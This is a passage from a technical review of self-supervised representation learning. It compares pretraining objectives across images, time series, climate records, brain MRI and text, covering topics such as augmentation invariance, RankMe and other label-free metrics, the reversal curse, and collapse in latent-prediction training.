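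The theory also says something about serving several tasks at once. If two attributes are uncorrelated and each view settles both, the cosine between their class directions is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-B_1)(1-B_2)}{B_1B_2}}$$

At $B_1=B_2=0.9$ this is 0.11, nearly a right angle, so a readout for one attribute hardly disturbs the other. Among 1,646 triplets of CelebA attributes, those with higher $B$ had less overlap between their directions.

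All of this assumes balanced tasks with two classes, and training that reaches the best possible solution. Luthra and colleagues leave imperfect training and tasks with many classes to future work. The formula also can't be used to predict which tasks the representation preserves when many features are equally stable, as in the datasets of Saunshi and colleagues.

### Forecasting from the augmentations alone

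A developer can often make a cruder forecast without a formula. Training an encoder to ignore a change in its input should help on tasks where the change is irrelevant and hurt on tasks where it matters. Ericsson and Gouk (2021) tested this in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* by training three ResNet-50s on ImageNet with the same contrastive method, MoCo v2. One used only crops and mirror flips, another only changes of colour and blur, and the third both. The table gives accuracy for two recognition tasks and $R^2$ for two tasks about position, all with linear readouts.

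| Encoder | Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Flower species | Facial landmarks (300W) | Body pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 55% | 21% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Crops and flips | 92% | 74% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Colour and blur | 84% | 20% | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Both | 96% | 83% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| All three trained encoders, joined | 95% | 81% | 0.65 | 0.33 |

The direction of most effects is what the augmentations suggest. Flowers differ in colour, and the encoder that learned to ignore colour identified them no better than random weights did. Locating landmarks depends on position, and an encoder that learned to ignore shifts and flips did this worse than random weights did. The sizes of the effects were harder to predict. Body pose also depends on position, yet the two specialised encoders performed equally well on it.

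Ericsson and Gouk also tested whether invariance to artificial changes extends to real ones. The crops-and-flips encoder gave more similar representations to photographs of one object from different angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 against 0.64 for the colour-and-blur encoder. For photographs of one material under lights of different colour temperature, the colour-and-blur encoder was more invariant, at 0.99 against 0.78. But when a spotlight moved around an object, the crops-and-flips encoder was more invariant, at 0.90 against 0.79. The researchers suggest that the moving light hides different parts of the object, so it acts partly like a crop. Someone predicting these results would probably have treated all lighting changes as changes in appearance, and so wrongly expected the colour-and-blur encoder to be more invariant to the moving spotlight.

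Joining the three representations gave strong results on every task. Part of the gain comes from using three encoders rather than one, since three copies trained with the standard augmentations averaged 0.69 over six tasks, against 0.71 for the specialised encoders. The clear difference was on the 300W landmarks, where the specialised encoders scored 0.65 and the copies 0.52.

Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, compared the effect of invariance on transfer with the effects of other choices. They pasted cut-out objects onto nature photographs and applied three of 18 kinds of change, such as rotation or blur. They then trained pairs of networks with labels. One network in each pair saw the changes used in the later task, while the other saw three different ones. On new objects, the matched network was always clearly better, and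 the gap between the two was larger than the differences from using five architectures or from varying the training set between 1,000 and 500,000 images. On CIFAR photographs, the effect was still substantial, but the number of training images mattered at least as much.

A second experiment shows that a pretraining task can remove information that would otherwise have survived. Speicher and colleagues pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a network to name the photograph's class, a task for which the objects were irrelevant. A linear readout of the network's representation identified the pasted object 15% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A linear readout of a network trained on the same photographs without the objects reached 56%.

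These networks learned from labels, which explicitly specify what is relevant, so the results apply to self-supervised training only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close for grouping objectives, where augmentations take the role of labels, and looser for reconstruction and latent prediction.

### Time series under one budget

Many intuitions about objectives come from photographs, so research on other kinds of data can test them. Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, compared seven objectives on records such as electricity use and sensor readings. The objectives were masked reconstruction, prediction of future patches, diffusion, DINO, a contrastive method, JEPA and LeJEPA. All seven used the same eight-layer transformer and about 680,000 unlabelled series, with comparable tuning.

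The table shows how often a pretrained encoder beat its control across all pairs of objective and dataset. For linear probes, the control is a frozen encoder with random weights. For fine-tuning, it is the same network trained from scratch on the task.

| Task | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies, scored by event | 33 of 35 | 24 of 35 |
| Detecting anomalies, full credit for finding one point in an event | 19 of 35 | 21 of 35 |
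| Classification | 29 of 63 | 42 of 63 |
| Forecasting (squared error) | 9 of 49 | 3 of 35 |

The forecasting results count against the idea that the objective most similar to the downstream task transfers best. Predicting future patches is itself a short forecast, so its inductive bias would be expected to suit forecasting. It led the other objectives on one of the forecasting datasets, but pretraining of any kind rarely beat a random frozen encoder, and fine-tuned networks mostly did worse than networks trained from scratch. One reason may be that forecasting relies on patterns specific to each dataset. Pretraining on the forecasting dataset's own data gave lower errors than pretraining on the general collection in 34 of 49 comparisons.

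LeJEPA had the highest accuracy on five of the nine classification datasets under a linear probe, but it never beat the random encoder at forecasting. Major and colleagues suggest that the term it uses to prevent collapse separates classes well but discards the smooth continuity that forecasting needs. They proposed this after seeing the scores, and their choice of augmentations could also explain the result. LeJEPA often collapsed with its usual augmentations, so they designed new views that remove or add fine fluctuations. This trains the encoder to ignore those fluctuations, which may matter for forecasting even if they look like noise.

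The ranking also depended on the readout. After fine-tuning, LeJEPA kept its lead on only two classification datasets. In forecasting, the diffusion objective did worse than the random encoder under a linear probe but had the lowest error on about 90% of datasets under a small nonlinear probe. Rankings of graph objectives had also changed with the architecture, so a prediction of which objective will do best has to specify the task, the readout and the network.

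### Climate, rivers and ecosystems

Rozanov, Renganathan and Kumar (2026), in *Catching the Imposter*, ran a similar comparison on daily weather and soil records for points across the world's land. Each input covers 30 days and 21 variables. They proposed an objective that replaces some variables with real values from other places and trains the encoder to spot the replacements. All seven objectives used the same architecture and training budget. The table shows results for five of them, averaged over three runs.

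| Objective | Climate type (30 classes) | River basin attributes, error (lower is better) | Streamflow, $R^2$ | Ecosystem respiration, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 85.9% | 0.600 | 0.370 | 0.300 |
| Predicting the next step | 65.7% | 0.720 | 0.352 | 0.447 |
| Reconstructing hidden variables | 72.0% | 0.681 | 0.378 | 0.418 |
| Reconstructing scattered hidden values | 63.3% | 0.704 | 0.384 | 0.338 |
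| Spotting swapped variables | 72.8% | 0.858 | 0.347 | 0.422 |

Here a prediction based on the objective would have been fairly accurate. The contrastive method paired two separate periods at the same place as views. The place's lasting traits are the same in both periods, while the weather changes from month to month. By the stability argument, the encoder should keep the climate type and the basin's attributes and lose much of what determines how much carbon dioxide an ecosystem releases on a particular day. The contrastive encoder did rank first on predicting climate type and basin attributes, and last on respiration.

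The result has a confound, however, because the inputs also included latitude and longitude, which are identical in any two periods at one place. A contrastive encoder could match its views from the coordinates, and coordinates alone predict climate well. The 85.9% may partly reflect that shortcut.

All three versions of reconstruction tried, including one that hides stretches of time, scored above every other objective on streamflow, the volume of water a river carries. Rozanov and colleagues attribute this to the history of rain and snow, which streamflow depends on and reconstruction preserves. That is plausible, but they gave the explanation after the comparison. Their explanation also implies that the contrastive encoder should have done much worse than reconstruction, yet the scores were close, at 0.370 and 0.384, with a standard deviation of up to 0.005 between runs.

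Rozanov and colleagues did state one hypothesis before these results, that their objective would capture information the others miss. To test it, they joined its representations to those of each other method. Scores improved on most tasks, by as much as 54.8% for net carbon exchange when they added it to the contrastive encoder's representation. That gain is large because the contrastive encoder scored poorly alone. The $R^2$ rose from 0.135 to about 0.21, still below the 0.223 that the new objective reached alone. Climate classification gives better evidence that the objectives capture different information. Adding the new objective's representation to that of the encoder that reconstructs scattered values raised accuracy on the 30 climate types by 18.5%, to about 75%, slightly above what either reached alone.

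### Brain scans, and a mask that was not neutral

*Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* compares a masked autoencoder with a JEPA on 58,781 scans from 8,769 people. The researchers scored each encoder by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing gives 0.5. The masked autoencoder had the higher AUC in all seven settings, both frozen and fine-tuned. With frozen encoders, it scored 0.914 against the JEPA's 0.680 for separating Alzheimer's patients from healthy people in one dataset, and 0.616 against 0.531 for autism.

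The masked autoencoder may have beaten the JEPA because disease shows up in fine anatomical detail, which reconstruction keeps and latent prediction drops, but the masks could also explain the result. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave both methods the same masks, which hid 75% of the scan as scattered single patches. In Xie and Alanwar's tests on photographs, scattered patches hurt latent prediction far more than pixel reconstruction, so an identical mask can heavily favour one objective. A JEPA trained with large blocks might still have lost to the masked autoencoder, but this comparison didn't test one.

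The researchers also added a loss that rewards the masked autoencoder for restoring fine detail. After fine-tuning, it raised the AUC for Alzheimer's disease from 0.866 to 0.945 in the same dataset, and for grading brain tumours from 0.770 to 0.833. It helped much less with autism and mild cognitive impairment. They attribute this difference to the signal each disease leaves, since tumours have sharp edges and varied texture while the signs of autism are faint and spread out. As support, they found that the tumour scans contained 1.93 times as much fine-detail energy as the autism scans.

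Much of the Alzheimer's gain comes from one of the five data splits, on which the ordinary masked autoencoder reached only 0.616, against 0.944 with the added loss. Over the other four splits, the averages were 0.929 without the added loss and 0.945 with it. With the encoder frozen, which rules out fine-tuning failures, the scores were 0.914 and 0.922. The tumour result is firmer because the gain remained with the encoder frozen (0.761 to 0.805).

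Fine-detail energy is easy to measure before any training, so the researchers could have used their explanation to rank all the datasets and predict which would gain most from the added loss. They measured it for only two datasets, which also differ in scanners and patients. Xie and Alanwar were stricter in their work on masks and set their criteria before training.

### Scores that need no labels

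If forecasts from the objective are unreliable, a developer might at least train several encoders and pick the best one without labels. The best-known score for this is RankMe, from Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*. It estimates how many directions a representation really uses. Let $\sigma_k$ be the singular values of the matrix of representations, which measure how much the data extend in each direction. Then

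$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

Four equal singular values give a score of 4. If one of the four accounts for 70% of the total and the others for 10% each, the score is about 2.6. A collapsed representation scores near 1.

Garrido and colleagues trained 110 encoders with five grouping methods and compared RankMe with accuracy on 11 datasets. Within a method, a higher rank generally went with better accuracy, and choosing settings by RankMe worked almost as well as choosing them with labels. They also found that a high rank was necessary but not sufficient for good accuracy. On a dataset of car models, the best VICReg encoder did not have the highest rank. They advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same method.

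The work of Luthra and colleagues shows why. Every whitened representation with $r$ features has the maximum RankMe of $r$, whichever features it contains. An encoder that kept colour and one that kept category could therefore have the same score, yet each would fail at the other's task. No score computed from the representation alone can distinguish the two tasks. Similarly, no single number could describe an encoder whose $B$ varied so much across 40 attributes. At best, such a score can predict average performance over the kinds of task people usually test.

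Comparisons in other fields support this. Among the climate encoders, the one trained with a simpler version of the swapping objective had the highest effective rank, 80.4, but the second-worst average placing across the seven tasks. In the brain scans, a JEPA with an added term that spreads out its features had the highest effective rank in most layers, but its frozen AUC for Alzheimer's disease was 0.709, far below the masked autoencoder's 0.914. Both comparisons go against Garrido and colleagues' advice because they compare different objectives, but a developer choosing between objectives needs that comparison.

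Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, tested such scores on 260 vision models and six datasets, ranging from everyday objects to overhead images of land. The most reliable predictor of accuracy was intrinsic dimensionality, the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally. A curled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimensionality of 2, although its points have three coordinates. The estimate uses only the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the logarithm of the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller averages $1/d$, so an average of 0.05 indicates 20 dimensions. Above about 20, the method tends to underestimate the dimensionality.

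Even this score worked better for some architectures and training objectives than for others. RankMe was weaker and less consistent, although the test differed from the original. Garrido and colleagues computed RankMe on the output of the projection head. Public models usually leave out the head, so Arputharaj and colleagues had to use the representation before it.

Another score, the condition number (the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest non-zero one), correlated with linear-probe accuracy only because of how the researchers fitted the probes. They solved a least-squares equation directly, which is less stable when the condition number is high, even if the representation is informative. The correlation disappeared with a nearest-neighbour test.

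## Does the argument hold for language?

Most of the evidence so far comes from images, where reconstructing the input has clear weaknesses. In text, reconstruction is the standard method. Large language models pretrain by predicting the next word, and the encoders used to classify and search documents have mostly pretrained by filling in hidden words. Reconstruction works much better for sentences than for photographs, mostly because of differences in the data, so the objective alone does not decide what a representation keeps.

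### Why restoring words works

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. To fill in "landlord", "not" or "deposit" in the sentence "The landlord has not returned the deposit since March," a network has to work out something about the situation. A photograph of the landlord would also record details such as the grain of a door and the angle of the light, which the writer left out. The writer has therefore done much of the abstraction that latent prediction is supposed to learn before training starts.

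Tokens also contribute unequally to the loss. A token that the network gives a probability of 0.99 adds 0.014 bits, and one that it gives 0.05 adds 4.3 bits. Most uses of "the" add almost nothing, so training concentrates on words that are harder to predict. Squared error on pixels favours whatever varies most, whether or not it is important. A high loss doesn't always mark an important token either, since the digits of a phone number are very hard to predict and understanding the text doesn't help.

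A language model gives a probability to every possible token. If a car is equally likely to be in the garage or in the street, the model can give each word a probability of one half, for a loss of 1 bit, whereas a network predicting pixels or vectors would have to average the two. The text also fixes the targets, so an encoder cannot lower its loss by making the targets for "garage" and "street" more alike.

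### Masked, left-to-right and denoising prediction

The main word-prediction objectives share one form:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t\in\Omega}\log p(x_t\mid \text{visible tokens})$$

In masked prediction, $\Omega$ is a random set of hidden tokens, which the network predicts from all the others, on both sides. In left-to-right prediction, $\Omega$ is every token, and the network predicts each one from only the tokens before it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats left-to-right prediction as a special case of masking in which the mask covers everything to the right. Denoising objectives damage a passage, for example by deleting several stretches of words, and train a decoder to write out the missing text from left to right. The encoder reads both sides of each gap.

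The pretraining objective limits what the vector for a single word can contain. In "The bank flooded" and "The bank lent him money", a left-to-right network computes the same vector for "bank", because that vector depends only on the word itself and the words before it. Only the vectors for later words can reflect which kind of bank is meant. A masked model uses the words on both sides, so its vector for "bank" can reflect the right sense.

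Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, tested how much this matters by training 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters. Models of the same size had the same architecture and saw the same text in the same order. The table shows scores for the 610-million-parameter models after 42,000 steps of pretraining, followed by fine-tuning. The last column is for a model that spent its first 10,000 pretraining steps on left-to-right prediction and the rest on masked prediction.

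| Task | Left-to-right | Masked | Left-to-right, then masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 83.6 | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| Tagging names of people and places | 92.7 | 92.2 | 93.1 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 42.1 | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Retrieving documents | 76.2 | 79.6 | 79.9 |

The effect varies more across tasks than the averages show. The two objectives scored nearly the same on judging whether a film review is positive (91.1 against 91.4), but masked prediction scored 7 points higher on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Almost two thirds of the gap in question answering comes from one dataset, on which the left-to-right model scored 0.4 and the masked model 39.9.

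The comparison somewhat favours masked prediction because all the models could attend in both directions during fine-tuning. The left-to-right models had never done this before and had at most 1,000 steps to adapt. But even after 2,000 further steps of masked pretraining, the left-to-right model's question-answering score had risen only to 47.9, and it took 22,000 steps to reach 66.6.

Left-to-right prediction learned faster at first. After 5,000 steps it led masked prediction by 6 points on classification and by almost 11 on retrieval. This is probably because it predicts every token, while these masked models predicted only 40% of them. That would also explain why it works well as a first stage. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) found that encoders already trained on masked prediction also benefited from switching to left-to-right prediction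 for a while and then switching back. The controlled study did not include denoising, so it can't show whether an encoder trained with denoising would do as well as the two-stage model.

The objective clearly matters for language, although less than the choice between pixels and representations did for images. Both objectives train the network to predict words, and they differ mainly in which other words it can see.

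### Facts that run one way

A left-to-right model that reads "Paris is the capital of France" is trained to predict "France" from "Paris", but not "Paris" from "France". Models that learn a fact in one direction often cannot give it in the other, a failure that Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributed it partly to the training objective. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) developed and tested that explanation.

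The probability of a pair of tokens can be written in two ways:

$$p(x_1,x_2)=p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)=p(x_2)\,p(x_1\mid x_2)$$

A passage of $D$ tokens has $D!$ such orderings, all describing the same distribution. In principle, a model that has learned one of them perfectly has everything it needs for the others. But to get $p(x_1\mid x_2)$ from the left-to-right terms, it would have to compare every possible $x_1$, which a network doesn't do when answering a question. Kitouni and colleagues call this failure to carry over from one ordering to another the factorization curse. It is another case of information that is present but not readable, though here the information is in the network's weights rather than in its representation of one input.

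They trained models on pairs of a key and a value, each a short sequence of tokens that appeared in no other pair. The models saw every pair and some of the questions, and then answered questions they had not seen.

| Training | Value from key | Key from value |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 100% | 0% |
| Left-to-right, also on passages with all tokens reversed | 100% | 0% |
| Masked, fixed share of tokens hidden | 21% | 22% |
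| Masked, share hidden drawn at random each time | 100% | 100% |

Reversing the tokens doesn't help because it also reverses names. A model trained on "York New" has not practised producing "New York". Reversing the order of whole names solved the task, but it requires identifying the names first. It can also teach the model false relations, because "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice. In a test with one-way relations, a model trained on reversed names answered for the wrong direction 44% of the time. Putting marker tokens around the reversed text reduced that to zero.

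Masking a fixed share of tokens also fails, but because part of a name usually stays visible and gives away the rest. If each token has a 15% chance of being hidden, a four-token name is fully hidden in only about one passage in 2,000. If the share is instead drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each passage, the whole name is hidden in one passage in five, though often along with much of the context.

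The remedy is weaker on more realistic text. On made-up biographies, the variable-rate model named a person from their birth date 68% of the time, compared with 0% for left-to-right training, but learning this took many times more passes through the data than learning the forward direction. On questions about Wikipedia passages, a small left-to-right model got 14% right in the forward direction and 4.3% backward. The variable-rate model got 11% and 7.9%, so some of the backward gain came at the expense of forward accuracy. Kitouni and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the objective, since guessing the last word of a novel from a little context is far harder than guessing the next word.

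Architecture may also contribute. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) attributes the curse to transformers' limited ability at binding, which means connecting separate pieces of information about one thing. Kitouni and colleagues got consistent results when they reran their experiments with one architecture for all the objectives. That rules out differences between their architectures as the cause, but not a weakness shared by all transformers. However, the variable-rate model was also a transformer and solved the key-and-value task, so any such weakness can't make the curse unavoidable. Semantic-aware permutation training, another remedy from 2024, also changes the order of the text the model learns from.

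### Predicting the representation of a missing word

Latent prediction lacks the fixed targets that stop a word-prediction model from lowering its loss by making the targets more alike. When the context allows both "garage" and "street", the encoder can lower its loss by giving the two words similar vectors.

Dinh and Vo (2026) argue in *The JEPA Paradox in Language* that this is why latent prediction has not caught on for text. They trained a 24-layer text encoder on 100,000 web sentences, hiding one to five short runs of words in each. For comparison, they trained I-JEPA on 100,000 ImageNet photographs with the same learning-rate schedule. Both models made 15 passes through their data.

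The text model's loss on held-out sentences rose sharply after about 9,340 steps. Its effective rank, a measure of how many directions the representations use, eventually fell from about 4.7 to 1.6, and the representations of different sentences became almost identical. The image model did not collapse. Shortly before the text model collapsed, Dinh and Vo sampled 16 plausible completions for each gap and measured how widely their vectors varied. The variance was 0.0116 for text, about twice the 0.0059 for images. Five more text models, each trained on a fresh sample of 100,000 sentences, also collapsed.

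The collapse is clearly reproducible under this recipe. The evidence that ambiguity caused it is weaker, for several reasons:

- The image variance came from adding slight noise to the same photograph, so it doesn't count the different objects that might fill a gap. The two variances therefore measure different things.
- The image model's effective rank never rose much above 4.8 out of a possible 1,280, so the comparison model had itself learned rather little.
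- Dinh and Vo argue that predictability fails first and collapse follows. In the five repeated runs, however, different sentences had nearly identical representations almost from the start.
- The breakdown came while the learning rate was still rising, so the optimisation may have played a part.

A second experiment gives better evidence. Dinh and Vo trained several methods on 3 million sentences for 10 passes, froze the encoders and tested them on sorting film reviews into two classes and the relation between two sentences into three.

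| Training | Film reviews | Sentence relations |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (masked word prediction) | 81.9% | 59.7% |
| Barlow Twins, two masked copies | 64.3% | 45.6% |
| BYOL, two masked copies | 50.2% | 34.3% |
| BYOL, the original and a copy with some words replaced | 61.8% | 44.0% |
| Latent prediction | 50.0% | 33.3% |

Latent prediction did no better than guessing. The two BYOL rows are the most informative because they differ only in their views. BYOL collapsed when both views had gaps and worked moderately well when one view was complete, as the ambiguity argument predicts.

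An older result shows that collapse is avoidable. In *data2vec*, Baevski, Hsu and colleagues (2022) trained a text encoder by latent prediction alone, and it outperformed a comparable RoBERTa, a well-known masked word model, on the GLUE benchmark of language understanding. They trained it for a million updates on batches of 256 sequences, about 190 times as many sequences as in Dinh and Vo's collapse experiment. Their target encoder also changed more slowly. They normalised each of ten layers before averaging them to form the targets, and they say this normalisation helps to prevent collapse. GLUE scores are measured after fine-tuning, so they don't show how much a linear probe could have read from the frozen encoder. But they do show that latent prediction can work for text even though a sentence has several possible completions. Dinh and Vo's small study is better read as evidence that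 the method is fragile when training is short.

Dinh and Vo also predict that LeJEPA's anti-collapse term would not be enough, though they have not yet tested this. The term keeps the representations spread out, but it controls only the total spread. That spread can come from differences between contexts, which are useful, and from differences between possible completions of the same context, which no predictor can anticipate.

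### What sentence embeddings may lose

The BYOL rows are also relevant to sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as a single vector for search and comparison. Grouping objectives usually train them by treating two versions of a sentence as equivalent. Dinh and Vo made some of their views by replacing 15–20% of the words with others that a language model found plausible. If "the train leaves at nine" becomes "the train leaves at seven", training teaches the encoder to ignore the time. Swapping "never" for "always" would teach it to ignore a negation. If the argument about invariance holds, embeddings trained on such views should lose numbers and negations. The grouping methods did worse than BERT on sentence relations, which fits this prediction because contradictions often depend on a single word, but they also did worse on film reviews. A direct test would compare embeddings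 of sentences that differ only in a number or a negation.

### Latent prediction beside word prediction

Hong (2026) shows in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* that a model can do well on one loss and badly on the other. A collapsed language model can have a latent loss of zero while predicting words no better than their overall frequencies allow. A model can also predict every next word perfectly while its hidden states drift in directions that don't affect its word output. This drift can accumulate when a model reasons by feeding its hidden state back into itself without writing words. In Hong's example, the squared error after eight such steps is eight times the squared error after one.

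Adding a word loss rules out the collapsed solution, and several recent methods combine it with a latent loss. LLM-JEPA fine-tunes a language model to predict the representation of one version of some content from another, such as a piece of code from its description. Dinh and Vo report that its accuracy on a task of writing text-search patterns was 57.3% with the word loss alone, 0% with the latent loss alone and 70.4% with both. The gain from 57.3% to 70.4% is more useful evidence than the 0%, which reveals little about how much the representation contained because a model trained only on the latent loss gets no practice at writing answers. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) points out that the method needs naturally paired data. *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) reports further gains on four datasets from storing earlier training pairs and replaying them.

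*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) avoids the ambiguity differently, by giving its predictor the actual next word along with the current hidden state. The predictor then predicts the next hidden state. Because its input specifies whether the next word is "garage" or "street", it has no alternatives to average. The remaining error comes mostly from information about the earlier text that is missing from the current hidden state, so the latent loss trains that state to summarize the text more fully.

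Those methods change models that also generate text. *Predict and Reconstruct* (Boukhari, 2026) instead compares two pure encoders pretrained on Wikipedia, one with masked word prediction alone and the other with latent prediction added. Under a linear probe, they scored within about a point of each other on three of four tasks, and the combined model scored 3 points higher on the fourth, recognising paraphrases. In a separate test, probes for word identity did 5 to 10 points worse on the combined model, while probes for meaning did about equally well on both. Adding latent prediction therefore made surface detail harder to read from the representation, as its supporters would expect, but didn't make meaning easier to read.

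Boukhari takes the more even spread of the combined model's embeddings as a sign of a better representation. On film reviews, the combined model's uniformity loss was −0.16, against −0.05 for the word-only model, but both are close to 0, the value for a collapsed encoder. Each model had only three passes through the data, and neither scored above about 51% on a three-way test of sentence relations.
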